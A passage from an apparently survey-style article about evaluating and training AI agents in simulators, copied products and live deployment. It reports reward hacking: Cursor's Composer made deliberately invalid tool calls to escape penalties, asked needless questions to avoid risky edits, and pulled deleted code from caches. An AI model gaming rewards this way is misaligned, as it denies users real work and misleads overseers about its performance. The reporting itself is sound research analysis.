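The rules missed many successes, and about a fifth of the attempts they passed were failures according to the human reviewers. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the reviewers ranked GPT-4o higher. Judging by the percentages, each agent made only about 78 attempts, so the reversal could be chance. The 24-point difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too large to be chance, and it is larger than any difference between live sites and replicas in WebHarbor.

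The problem remains even with better rules. On WebHarbor's test set, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% when scripts checked the final state and 95.4% when an AI judge did the scoring. Wang and colleagues had removed tasks on which the two methods often disagreed, so the difference would probably have been larger otherwise.

Audits have found many faulty tasks. A May 2026 release of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal, changed 28 tasks. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required the dialect of another database system. Other tasks had broken because outside software had changed or the agent didn't have enough computing resources. After the corrections, at least one agent solved each task, including some that none had solved before. A later version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, corrected 19 tasks and removed those that all the latest models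 solved five times out of five. Corrections tend to raise scores and removals to lower them, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

XLANG, the research group that created the desktop benchmark OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in it, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and unreliable scoring. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* provides a corrected set of WebArena tasks and a scorer that checks the agent's answer and recorded network traffic. Many of the Terminal-Bench corrections began with user reports. Users have more reason to report a task that wrongly failed their agent than one that wrongly passed it, so audits that depend on these reports probably undercount false successes.

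An agent can also adapt to a scorer's peculiarities. One AndroidWorld task asks for the first calendar event after a certain time, and its scorer counts an event that starts at exactly that time as "after" it. The final system that Favreau and colleagues tested has a general rule to include items exactly at a stated limit unless the user says "strictly". The rule suits this scorer, but a user who asks what comes after a 3 p.m. meeting may not want to hear about the meeting itself. Tests for code have a related weakness, since a project's maintainers might reject a program that gives the right output if it is hard to read or duplicates existing code.

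### The case against live sites

Live tests go out of date quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They promised to replace broken tasks in their own benchmark with new ones of similar difficulty, which keeps it usable but means that agents tested a year apart may face different tasks. *WebChoreArena* (2025), whose tasks involve collecting large amounts of information, uses WebArena's simulated sites because product lists and review counts on real sites change too often for a fixed answer to stay correct. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that nobody can rerun an old test on a version of a website that no longer exists.

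Websites also block agents, and *TimeWarp* expects their defences to become stricter. Xue and colleagues removed sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web in 2025, but Wang and colleagues still found more than a third of its tasks blocked in 2026. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites mix the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions. A developer who wants to improve an agent's navigation should exclude blocked attempts, but a measure of how often customers get what they asked for, such as a plane ticket, should count them as failures.

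A live website is also a poor place to test rare problems. Garg and colleagues note that researchers can't make a real shop run out of stock or respond slowly on demand. They add that agents may spend real money or alter real accounts. Most live benchmarks avoid this danger by giving agents little to change. According to *WebHarbor*, none of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks requires a login, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 explicitly asks the agent to sign in. In WebHarbor's replicas, 32% of the tasks require a login and 36% change stored data, such as bookings or saved items.

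*ClawBench* (2026) tests tasks that change data on live platforms, which makes its results less repeatable. Most other benchmarks that use live sites consist mainly of searches, filters and comparisons, so an agent could do well on all of them without ever issuing a refund.

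## Training in simulation and testing outside it

A developer who trains an agent in a simulator needs to know how much of the improvement carries over outside it. In the invented refund example, agent C gained 12 points in the mock and 4 with live customers, so it retained a third of its gain. Several teams have measured this carryover for real agents, but none tested them in production. One used a physical phone, and most of the others used a benchmark's own test software.

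### How an agent learns in a simulator

Reinforcement learning in a simulator repeats the loop of `reset` and `step` many times. After each batch of episodes, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions from better episodes more likely. After many updates, the developers stop training and run the agent in a different environment.

MobileGym, DreamGym and Simia, the three main experiments below, all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to decide which attempts were better. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and each attempt receives an advantage

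A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If three of eight refund attempts succeed with a reward of 1, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.3 and each failure about −0.8. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing. GRPO therefore needs tasks of middling difficulty and a way to return to exactly the same state. A live payment provider offers no such reset.

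The simulator can be a program with a stored state, like the shop's mock, or a language model that generates each new state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), recommends programs where code can express the rules, and language models where the rules are too open-ended to code.

### From a simulated phone to a physical one

*MOBILEGYM* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an Android phone in a web browser, with 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps. The agent sees only screenshots, but the researchers can read, edit and copy the phone's entire state, so they can start eight attempts from the same state and then list everything each one changed. One server ran 256 of these simulated phones at once.

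Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on 160 simulated tasks. Its reward was the share of a task's goals it met, minus penalties for making unintended changes, declaring success too early or continuing after the task was finished. Training took only ten updates, each of which seems to have used eight attempts at each of 12 tasks. That would make 960 attempts in total, covering at most 120 of the 160 tasks.

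On a separate set of 256 simulated tasks, success rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. The team then tested the model on 59 of these tasks, using the actual apps on a Redmi phone.

| Setting | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, average of four runs | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Physical phone, one run | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |

The gain on the phone was 95.1% of the gain in simulation, but the 59 tasks behind that figure are not a random sample. Wu and colleagues ran the model four times on every task in the simulator, both before and after training, and grouped the tasks by result. The model went from mostly failing to mostly passing on 26 tasks, mostly passed both times on 21, had mixed results on 20 and mostly failed both times on 189. The team took the 67 tasks in the first three groups and dropped eight that it couldn't run safely or in an equivalent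 form on the phone. The 95.1% therefore applies only to tasks on which the model had some success in simulation. The team also tried 15 of the other 189 tasks, chosen at random, on the phone, and the model failed all of them both before and after training. Fifteen failures out of 15 are still consistent with a success rate of up to 18%.

The simulated scores apparently come from the same runs that were used to sort the tasks. Some of the 26 tasks are probably in the group partly by luck, so new simulated runs would probably show a gain of less than 42.8 points. This bias would make the retained share look too small.

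Chance is a bigger problem. On the phone, the model passed 19 of 59 tasks before training and 43 afterwards. If the runs are independent, the standard error of each percentage is √(p(1 − p)/59), or about 6 points, and the standard error of the difference is 8.4 points. The 95% range for the gain is then 24 to 57 points, or a retained share of 57% to 134%. A paired calculation would narrow the range because the model attempted the same tasks both times. But even if no task went from success to failure, the range for the retained share would be about 66% to 124%. The phone test is good evidence of a large gain, but it is too small to show whether the model kept three quarters of its gain from simulation or all of it.

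Scoring errors also matter at this sample size. A vision-language model judged the phone attempts and got 12 of 118 verdicts wrong. The team corrected these by hand. Without the corrections, the retained share would have been 87%.

One task shows what the agent may have learned. It had to post in a Reddit community that requires a label on every post, a requirement it had not encountered in training. Before training, the agent kept pressing the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. After training, it pressed the button twice, noticed the asterisk beside the label field, chose a label and finished in 22 steps.

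MobileGym doesn't reproduce the servers behind the apps. It leaves out fraud checks, sudden delays, server-side policy changes and live recommendations unless a researcher adds them as stored data. Its imitation apps have only the main features of the originals. The physical phone ran the actual apps, so the agent could have met some of these conditions there. But the team dropped eight tasks, four of which involved irreversible actions, such as permanent changes to an account. Those four are the tasks most like issuing a refund. Wu and colleagues describe the phone test as an "existence proof", not a comprehensive study of transfer.

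### A language model that invents the next page

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which uses a language model as the simulator. The model writes a short description of what is on a web page instead of the page's code. At each step it receives the task, the history of the attempt, the agent's latest action and a few similar steps from earlier attempts. It reasons about what the action would cause, then writes the next state and the reward, which is 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. The same model also creates new tasks. It picks tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, since the agent learns most from those under GRPO, and writes harder variations of them.

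Chen and colleagues trained three small open models with GRPO, which compares attempts in a group, and with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates how good each state is. They tested the agents on an imitation shop (WebShop), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. In their paper, "real" refers to the software of these benchmarks. The table gives the average of the six results for each kind of training.

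| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the benchmark | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| In DreamGym | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| In DreamGym, then on the benchmark | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

With no real steps, DreamGym nearly matched benchmark training on WebShop but scored 5.6 points lower on ALFWorld. With 5,000 real steps added, its average on each of the three benchmarks was higher than that of training with 80,000 real steps, although three of the 12 individual results on WebShop and ALFWorld were slightly lower. Simulation therefore seems more useful as preparation for real training than as a replacement for it.

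The zero in the table covers only the agent's own training. Chen and colleagues had already trained the simulator on recorded steps from the real benchmarks, and DreamGym's store of earlier experience also began with real recordings. A shop would need similar recordings of its own systems, but DreamGym needs relatively few. On WebShop, a simulator trained on 10,000 recorded steps was enough for the agent to pass 50%.

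The DreamGym paper reports its WebArena-Lite results inconsistently. In the version dated 7 November 2025, the text gives success rates above 30% for all models, but the table lists 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym. The abstract's "over 30%" fits the table if it means a relative improvement over the best alternative. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the difference between success rates of 6.4% and 11.8% is about nine tasks.

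This advantage may come at least as much from the simulator's supply of new tasks of the right difficulty as from its imitation of websites. When Chen and colleagues switched off the creation of new tasks, success on WebArena-Lite fell from 13.3% to 7.3%. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the three models, also scored 7.3% after GRPO training on the benchmark itself.

### When simulated training beat the benchmark

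Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used OpenAI's o4-mini as a simulator without training it for the job. Their system, Simia, gives o4-mini the tool descriptions, the format of the replies, the history and one example trajectory. The model then generates each reply and, at the end, a verdict on whether the agent succeeded.

They compared this with training on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, already trained on synthetic examples. They trained it further on tasks with one app and tested it on tasks with two or three, using OfficeBench's own software.

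| Reinforcement learning | Two apps | Three apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| On OfficeBench | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| In the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that o4-mini gave more helpful feedback than OfficeBench, which returns short, fixed error messages. For example, o4-mini explained that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct the mistake and earn the reward. They illustrate this with a single case and didn't test it by adding explanations to OfficeBench's messages. The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues gives another possible explanation, that simulated replies are more consistent than those of a noisy real environment.

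o4-mini may also have acted as a tutor. It scored 78.6% on these tasks itself, so it could often recognise what the agent should have done. If that is the reason, the result shows the value of a stronger model's hints, and a less faithful simulator could be a better teacher than an exact copy. The lead may also be partly chance. Judging by the percentages, the two tests had about 51 and 55 tasks, so simulated training was ahead by two or three tasks in each.

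Helpful feedback in simulation may also leave an agent less prepared for deployment. If a simulated payment service explains every rejected refund, the agent gets no practice with the bare error code that an actual provider might return. The trained agent coped with OfficeBench's terse messages, but neither this experiment nor DreamGym tested agents on systems that anyone uses for work.

### Drift in unfamiliar states

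A simulator that helps early in training may do harm later, when the agent reaches the kind of unrecorded states that Dann and colleagues warn about. In those states, a language model acting as the simulator still produces a plausible reply, but the reply may no longer resemble what the real system would return. Li, Wang and colleagues call this "hallucination drift" and describe it as a recurring failure of training inside such simulators.

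In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate more than 20,000 tools, then used it to train agents, which they tested on the actual tools. For web search, which resembled tools in the simulator's training data, an agent trained only in simulation scored 0.418. An agent trained with a commercial search service scored 0.424, but each of its training steps took about six times as long. During training, however, the simulator received the correct answers and built its search results around them, which is possible only when the answers are known.

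The result was different for a document-retrieval tool. Ren and colleagues had removed similar tools from the simulator's training data. When an agent trained only in simulation, its accuracy on the actual tool rose to 0.34 after 40 steps and then collapsed, which they attribute to accumulating errors. An agent that trained in simulation for 30 steps and then with the actual tool for 70 reached 0.41, about the same as one that used the actual tool throughout. This agrees with DreamGym's results, but a developer can find the right moment to switch only by testing the agent on the actual tool during training.

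Ren and colleagues also compared their invented tools with more than 39,000 published ones and found an overlap of just over 20%. Most tools tied to a particular service, such as Slack or GitHub, were outside the overlap, and tools for the shop's payment provider probably would be too.

Simulators also tend to be less reliable when a reply depends on an earlier change. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues at Apple, 2026) used a language model to simulate 65 invented apps and had another model judge 26,716 of the replies. The judge accepted 96.0% overall, but only 88.7% of those that depended on an earlier write, such as the reply when a support agent looks up an order after refunding it. The trajectories averaged about 27 calls, so if errors were independent, a 4% error rate would put at least one faulty reply in about two thirds of them.

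Training on these imperfect replies still helped. Lee and colleagues used the recorded attempts for supervised fine-tuning and tested the trained models on AppWorld, whose imitation apps did not appear in the training data. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 25.2% to 74.5%. Part of this gain comes from copying the model that produced the examples, which scores 86.5%. Qwen3.5-9B reached only 58.7% when its training examples came from a simulator that had no access to the earlier calls, and training on those examples gave worse results in all 28 comparisons across models and tests.

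The range of simulated apps also matters. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on Simia's published examples, which imitate OfficeBench's tools. This helped several models on OfficeBench, but Qwen3-14B's success rate on AppWorld fell from 33.2% to 6.5%. They attribute the drop to the narrow range of apps. The format may also have contributed, since AppWorld expects Python code and OfficeBench expects a different kind of tool call. In a better-controlled test, they spread their own examples over more subject areas while keeping the total at 3,524. Going from three to twelve areas raised Qwen3.5-9B's combined score on the two benchmarks from 62.5% to 67.7%.

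Developers can limit drift by storing the state in a database, as a mock does, by restricting the model to a fixed output format, or by continuing to retrain the model as the agent changes. Li, Wang and colleagues note that the first two remedies use techniques from simulators written as programs, and that nobody has found a way to keep a free-form simulator accurate while an agent explores.

### Physical phones as the main training ground

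The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi's SeerRay Team, describes an agent trained mainly on hundreds of physical phones and dozens of tablets rather than in simulation. Many commercial apps detect emulators and don't run reliably on them, and interruptions common in real use, such as expired logins, payment checks, CAPTCHAs and fraud controls, are hard to reproduce. The team names MobileGym as an example of the synthetic approach it decided against.

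The team still used simulation for part of the training. It ran apps that worked reliably on virtual devices in hundreds of sandboxes, and the last stage of reinforcement learning combined hundreds of emulators with a group of phones. The team also trained the agent on its failures. Annotators replayed a failed attempt, found the first decisive mistake and recorded the correct action. If a stronger model gave the agent's actions low scores for several steps in a row, it briefly took over and corrected the attempt, so that the agent could learn to recover from its own errors.

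The team wrote RealMobile, a test set of 100 tasks in 14 live apps on physical phones. The open models it compared all scored between 67% and 78% on AndroidWorld's emulated phone, but at most 33% on RealMobile. The team concludes that training on emulators and public benchmarks transfers poorly to real phones. Results from MobileGym make that conclusion less certain.

| Model | AndroidWorld (emulator) | MobileGym (simulator) | RealMobile (phones) |
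|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 73.7% | 15.4% | 16.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking | 71.6% | 15.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 58.8% | 85.0% |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | 78.9% | – | 72.0% |

The first three models did no better in MobileGym's simulated apps than on physical phones, so the low scores on RealMobile may be due to harder tasks. More than half of RealMobile's tasks involve several apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, also beat Xiaomi's agent by 13 points.

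Xiaomi-GUI-0's score is impressive for a model built on an open one with 30 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how much training on real phones helped. The team also used about 1.2 million recorded steps, corrections by annotators and help from a stronger model. A direct comparison would mean training the same model on the same tasks, once with real phones and once with only emulators. The team also wrote the test, RealMobile, which stops at the last confirmation page before any payment, so it can't show what the agent would do if a payment timed out.

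## Training in copies of the product and on live users

Xiaomi's team used physical phones partly because many commercial apps don't run reliably on emulators. A company that trains an agent for its own product can instead copy the product, or release the agent to customers and train on their reactions. Cursor, whose coding agent edits a programmer's files and runs commands, has done both. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). According to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), the tool has since become Grok Build but kept its agent software.

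### A second Cursor for training

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained a model for this agent. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate Cursor sessions.

Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same kinds of tools it would have in the product. Some of these, such as semantic search, which finds code by its meaning, depend on Cursor's servers. The company therefore runs a "shadow deployment", a second installation of its server software, for training. Cursor deliberately made some tools in this copy check their inputs more strictly than in production, to teach the model precision, and left others out. To measure how the model will behave for customers, Cursor tests it with a fixed version of the production servers and the Cursor app.

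Cursor runs each attempt in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a full set of programming tools and a browser, so a destructive command harms nothing outside it. The system can copy a machine's files and memory partway through an attempt. Requests to the internet pass through a proxy that applies access rules and removes sensitive headers. To make the machine more like a user's, Cursor redirects the traffic at a lower level than the computer's settings, where a proxy usually shows up. The online shop would need a payment service that accepts the agent's usual credentials and enforces the usual limits but moves no money.

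Training also starts many attempts at once. Each of Cursor's clusters can launch more than 500 virtual machines per second and manage hundreds of thousands. A copy of the shop built for ordinary traffic might time out under that load, and the agent would then train on delays that the shop's customers never experience.

Coding is an unusually easy case. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano points out that GitHub has a huge supply of code that a model can turn into working environments by installing the required software. The hard part is tasks that need other services, such as a running database. There is no comparable public collection of working shops with their order histories.

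### Tasks from engineers' own requests

Cursor also built its internal benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' sessions. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives the company a realistic request and a solution that an engineer accepted. In one task, the engineer reports that a job failed with an error even though its second and third attempts had succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, but the cause is a bug in a tool that converts the code before it runs.

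The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one request that consists of an error report and the word "fix". The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software repairs.

However, CursorBench may leave out some of the worst failures, because if an agent did so badly that the engineer gave up, there was no finished code to trace back. Cursor's engineers are also unlikely to be typical customers.

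Composer 2 improved far more on CursorBench than on public benchmarks. The figures in brackets use the Kimi K2.5 scores that its developer reported.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's software | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% (50.8%) | 61.7% | 14.4 points (10.9) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% (73.0%) | 73.7% | 8.6 points (0.7) |

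On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 did almost as well with its own developer's software as Composer 2 did with Cursor's. Much of Composer 2's gain on that benchmark may therefore come from learning to use Cursor's tools, which is valuable to Cursor's customers but different from getting better at programming. The gains also include the effect of additional training on code, so they don't show how much the copied environment contributed.

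*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, came third on several independent benchmarks but first on CursorBench when all models used their default settings. CursorBench may be closer to real work, or Composer may be better adapted to Cursor's way of testing. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark doesn't show which explanation is right, because its scores come from Cursor's own leaderboard.

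### User reactions as the reward

Even a perfect copy of a programmer's computer has no programmer in it. Cursor first trained on real users' reactions with Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit while someone types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

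0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets more reward on average by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and staying silent when it is lower. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users mainly benefited from seeing fewer bad suggestions.

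Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same approach for the full agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version. It converts users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust the model, and runs tests on the new version, including CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the standard training method requires actions from the version being trained, and old sessions show how users reacted to an earlier one.

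Live training supplements simulation but can't replace it. A simulator can give the model 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, and comparing them shows which actions helped. A user's request produces only one attempt, so a bad result could mean that the model did poorly or that the request was hard. Cursor needs very large batches to average out this noise. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, a 2026 position paper, warns that a learning method tuned on many parallel copies can be much slower with the single environment available in deployment. Cursor has many users working in parallel, but it can't return any of them to the same starting point. The model must also be good before live training begins, because people won't keep using a bad one.

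Cursor improved Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, by training it on live users. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results, the newly trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

### How the model gamed the reward

Cursor initially discarded sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call brings no penalty. The discarded sessions couldn't reward the model directly, but penalties for genuine failures probably made valid calls less likely on such tasks, which left invalid calls relatively more likely.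 Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

The second case was harder to recognise because a good agent should ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and it began to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the edit rate. Jackson and his co-authors don't give the new formula.

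Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such gaming is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, since users notice when the agent doesn't help. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Cursor's experience supports this only in part, because monitoring revealed the needless questions, and monitoring also works in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. Automated monitoring tools caught the model recovering part of the deleted code's definition from a leftover cache file in one case, and decompiling a program to reconstruct the missing interface in another.

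### What the A/B test measures

The A/B test is stronger evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because its results come from people doing their own work. But Cursor measured its own product and published neither the number of users nor margins of error. The 2.28% could also be either a relative change or a change in percentage points. If users originally kept 80% of edits, a relative change would raise that share to 81.8%, and a percentage-point change would raise it to 82.3%.

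A more serious problem is that the measures resemble the reward. Training on users' reactions should improve those reactions even if the code gets no better. The share of edits that users keep can also rise because the agent avoids difficult work. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If it had asked questions instead of making the ten riskiest edits, five of which users kept, users would have kept 75 of 90, or 83%, but the agent would have made fewer useful changes. Cursor says it corrected this behaviour, but the three published results don't include the number of edits each version made.

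Users can also approve of bad work. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, while a security flaw may stay hidden for months. ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*, which summarizes a discussion among Cursor's team, notes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons mostly record the opinions of people who like to click them. The team also considered whether users switch to another model or leave the product, a signal that is harder to misread but slower to appear.

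For the online shop, customer satisfaction alone would be a dangerous reward. A customer who is refunded $160 for an $80 lamp is unlikely to complain, and one who is correctly refused a refund may be furious. The shop would have to combine customers' reactions with a check of its own accounts.

### No direct test of whether fidelity pays

Cursor's A/B test compared versions of a model before and after live training. It did not compare a model trained in a rough simulation with one trained in a close copy of the product, and a literature search found no published experiment that made this comparison using results in production.

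In the closest controlled comparison, the OfficeBench experiment, Li, Inan and colleagues got better results from training agents on imitated tools than on the benchmark's own tools, but they judged the agents by benchmark scores. They did not try the same comparison on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, because even its "real" version needs simulated users.

Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, also copied its production tools to train a model that finds bugs. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported bugs that are real with the share of real bugs that the model finds. On new tasks from the same source as the training data, the model trailed Opus 4.6 by 0.09 before training and matched it afterwards. On bugs from Cognition's own codebase, training narrowed the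 gap from 0.49 to 0.29. Both tests used the same tools, so copying them wasn't enough to prepare the model for different bugs.

Early trials by colleagues may have helped Cognition more than copying the product did. The colleagues complained that the model reported bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The model had no efficient tool for this, and an exact copy of the original product would have lacked one too. When the developers realised the tool was missing, they added one to both Windsurf and the training environment and trained the model again.

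Other researchers also credit realism without isolating its effect. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated company, attributes the agents' success on other tasks to varied work, detailed scoring by experts and realistic workflows, but it introduced all three together. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that high fidelity helps but isn't enough if developers set the wrong task or reward.

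Cursor is well placed to run the missing experiment. It could train two models from the same starting point, with the same tasks, number of attempts and reward, but give one the shadow deployment and the other simplified tools. It could then randomly assign users to the two models and compare how much of each model's code survived. Cursor already tests individual features in a similar way. Jain describes an experiment that removed semantic search from the live product and found that the feature mattered most for questions about large codebases.

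### Private data, old copies and untested models

A realistic copy often needs realistic data, which for a shop includes names, addresses and complaints. Masking this data protects customers but can remove problems the agent must learn to handle, such as one person with two slightly different accounts. Cursor avoids part of the privacy problem in CursorBench by using its own engineers' sessions. Live training still has this problem because it uses customers' interactions with the agent as training data. The published description of the method doesn't cover how Cursor obtains consent or what it does with private code. Deleting the recordings later wouldn't necessarily remove what a model has memorised from them.

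Data can also be used outside the product that collected it. Elon Musk wrote in a post, reproduced by Backlist, that "a lot of Cursor data" went into further training of a Grok model. He didn't specify in the post whether this included customers' code.

Copies also go out of date. Sharing the production software keeps Cursor's training tools current, but the tasks also change. Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, and the third version roughly doubled the size of the tasks. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on that version, while the much newer Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on version 4.1, according to Cursor. These scores aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. Jain lists tasks that interact with outside services as an unsolved problem.

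Live training avoids stale tasks by having users test new versions. Cursor's five-hour cycle lets it release four new versions in a day, and each one reaches users after only automated checks. Those checks can miss problems, especially rare failures. Jain reports that live experiments catch declines in quality that the offline tests don't.

A programmer can usually inspect an edit and undo it, but the shop's customers can't check and reverse what its agent does, and any refunds a new version tries out are paid with the shop's money. The five-hour cycle would also be too short to catch many of the agent's mistakes, which customers may notice only weeks later. Cursor expects a similar problem as its agents take on longer tasks and users respond less often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, since users will judge a finished piece of work, but a faulty model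 may be live for longer before anyone notices.

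## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked after release

Cursor's live experiments can reveal problems that its earlier tests missed, but only once customers are using the new model. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has tried to estimate how often it will misbehave in real use, and then to check the estimates against what happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method Deployment Simulation and test it on three releases of GPT-5-series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Unlike most transfer experiments, theirs uses production itself as the real setting. The main test covers chat, and the evidence for agents is much more limited.

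### One new response to a real conversation

To forecast how often a candidate model, X, will misbehave after release, researchers take recent conversations with the current model, Y, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. X then writes the next response in an environment meant to resemble production. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. They then finalise the instructions for a language model that labels the responses, and use its labels to calculate a forecast rate for each kind of misbehaviour. If the company releases X, the researchers label real conversations with it in the same way and compare the rates.

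Williams and colleagues forecast how often model X will misbehave in real use by having it respond to openings from conversations with model Y. They write these responses as X → Y. For a category of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of these responses that contain it, which they use to estimate r_c(X), the share of X's responses that contain it in real use. To forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, for example, they gave it openings from conversations with GPT-5.2 and measured r_c(5.4 → 5.2).

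The online shop could do the same with its recorded chats. A new model would write the next message to each customer, and the shop would count how often the model promised a refund that the policy forbids. Replayed chats contain no customer reply to the new model's message. Deployment Simulation avoids this common problem by ending after one response, so it can't show whether a customer would talk the agent into a second refund later in the chat. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

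The same model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the responses before and after release. If it misses half of all lies in both sets, the two rates can still match. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the model will apply the labels at the predicted rate in production, even if the labels are wrong.

### The data and the blinding

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They included only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and software removed identifying details. They excluded business accounts, API use, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The models could use tools such as a browser, but most long agentic tasks were outside the sample.

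The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of these nine, "confirmation hacking", means asking needless questions instead of doing the work, much as Cursor's Composer learned to do.

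The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reported results on these in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. Because the prompts are deliberately difficult, the researchers used earlier releases to estimate what production rate a given score corresponds to.

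The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blinded, but only the first set, registered on 6 March 2026, was made before release. Williams and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day. After looking, they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made their own method look worse. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

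### Did misbehaviour rise or fall?

In the nine harmful-content categories for which both methods were available, there were 13 cases where a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

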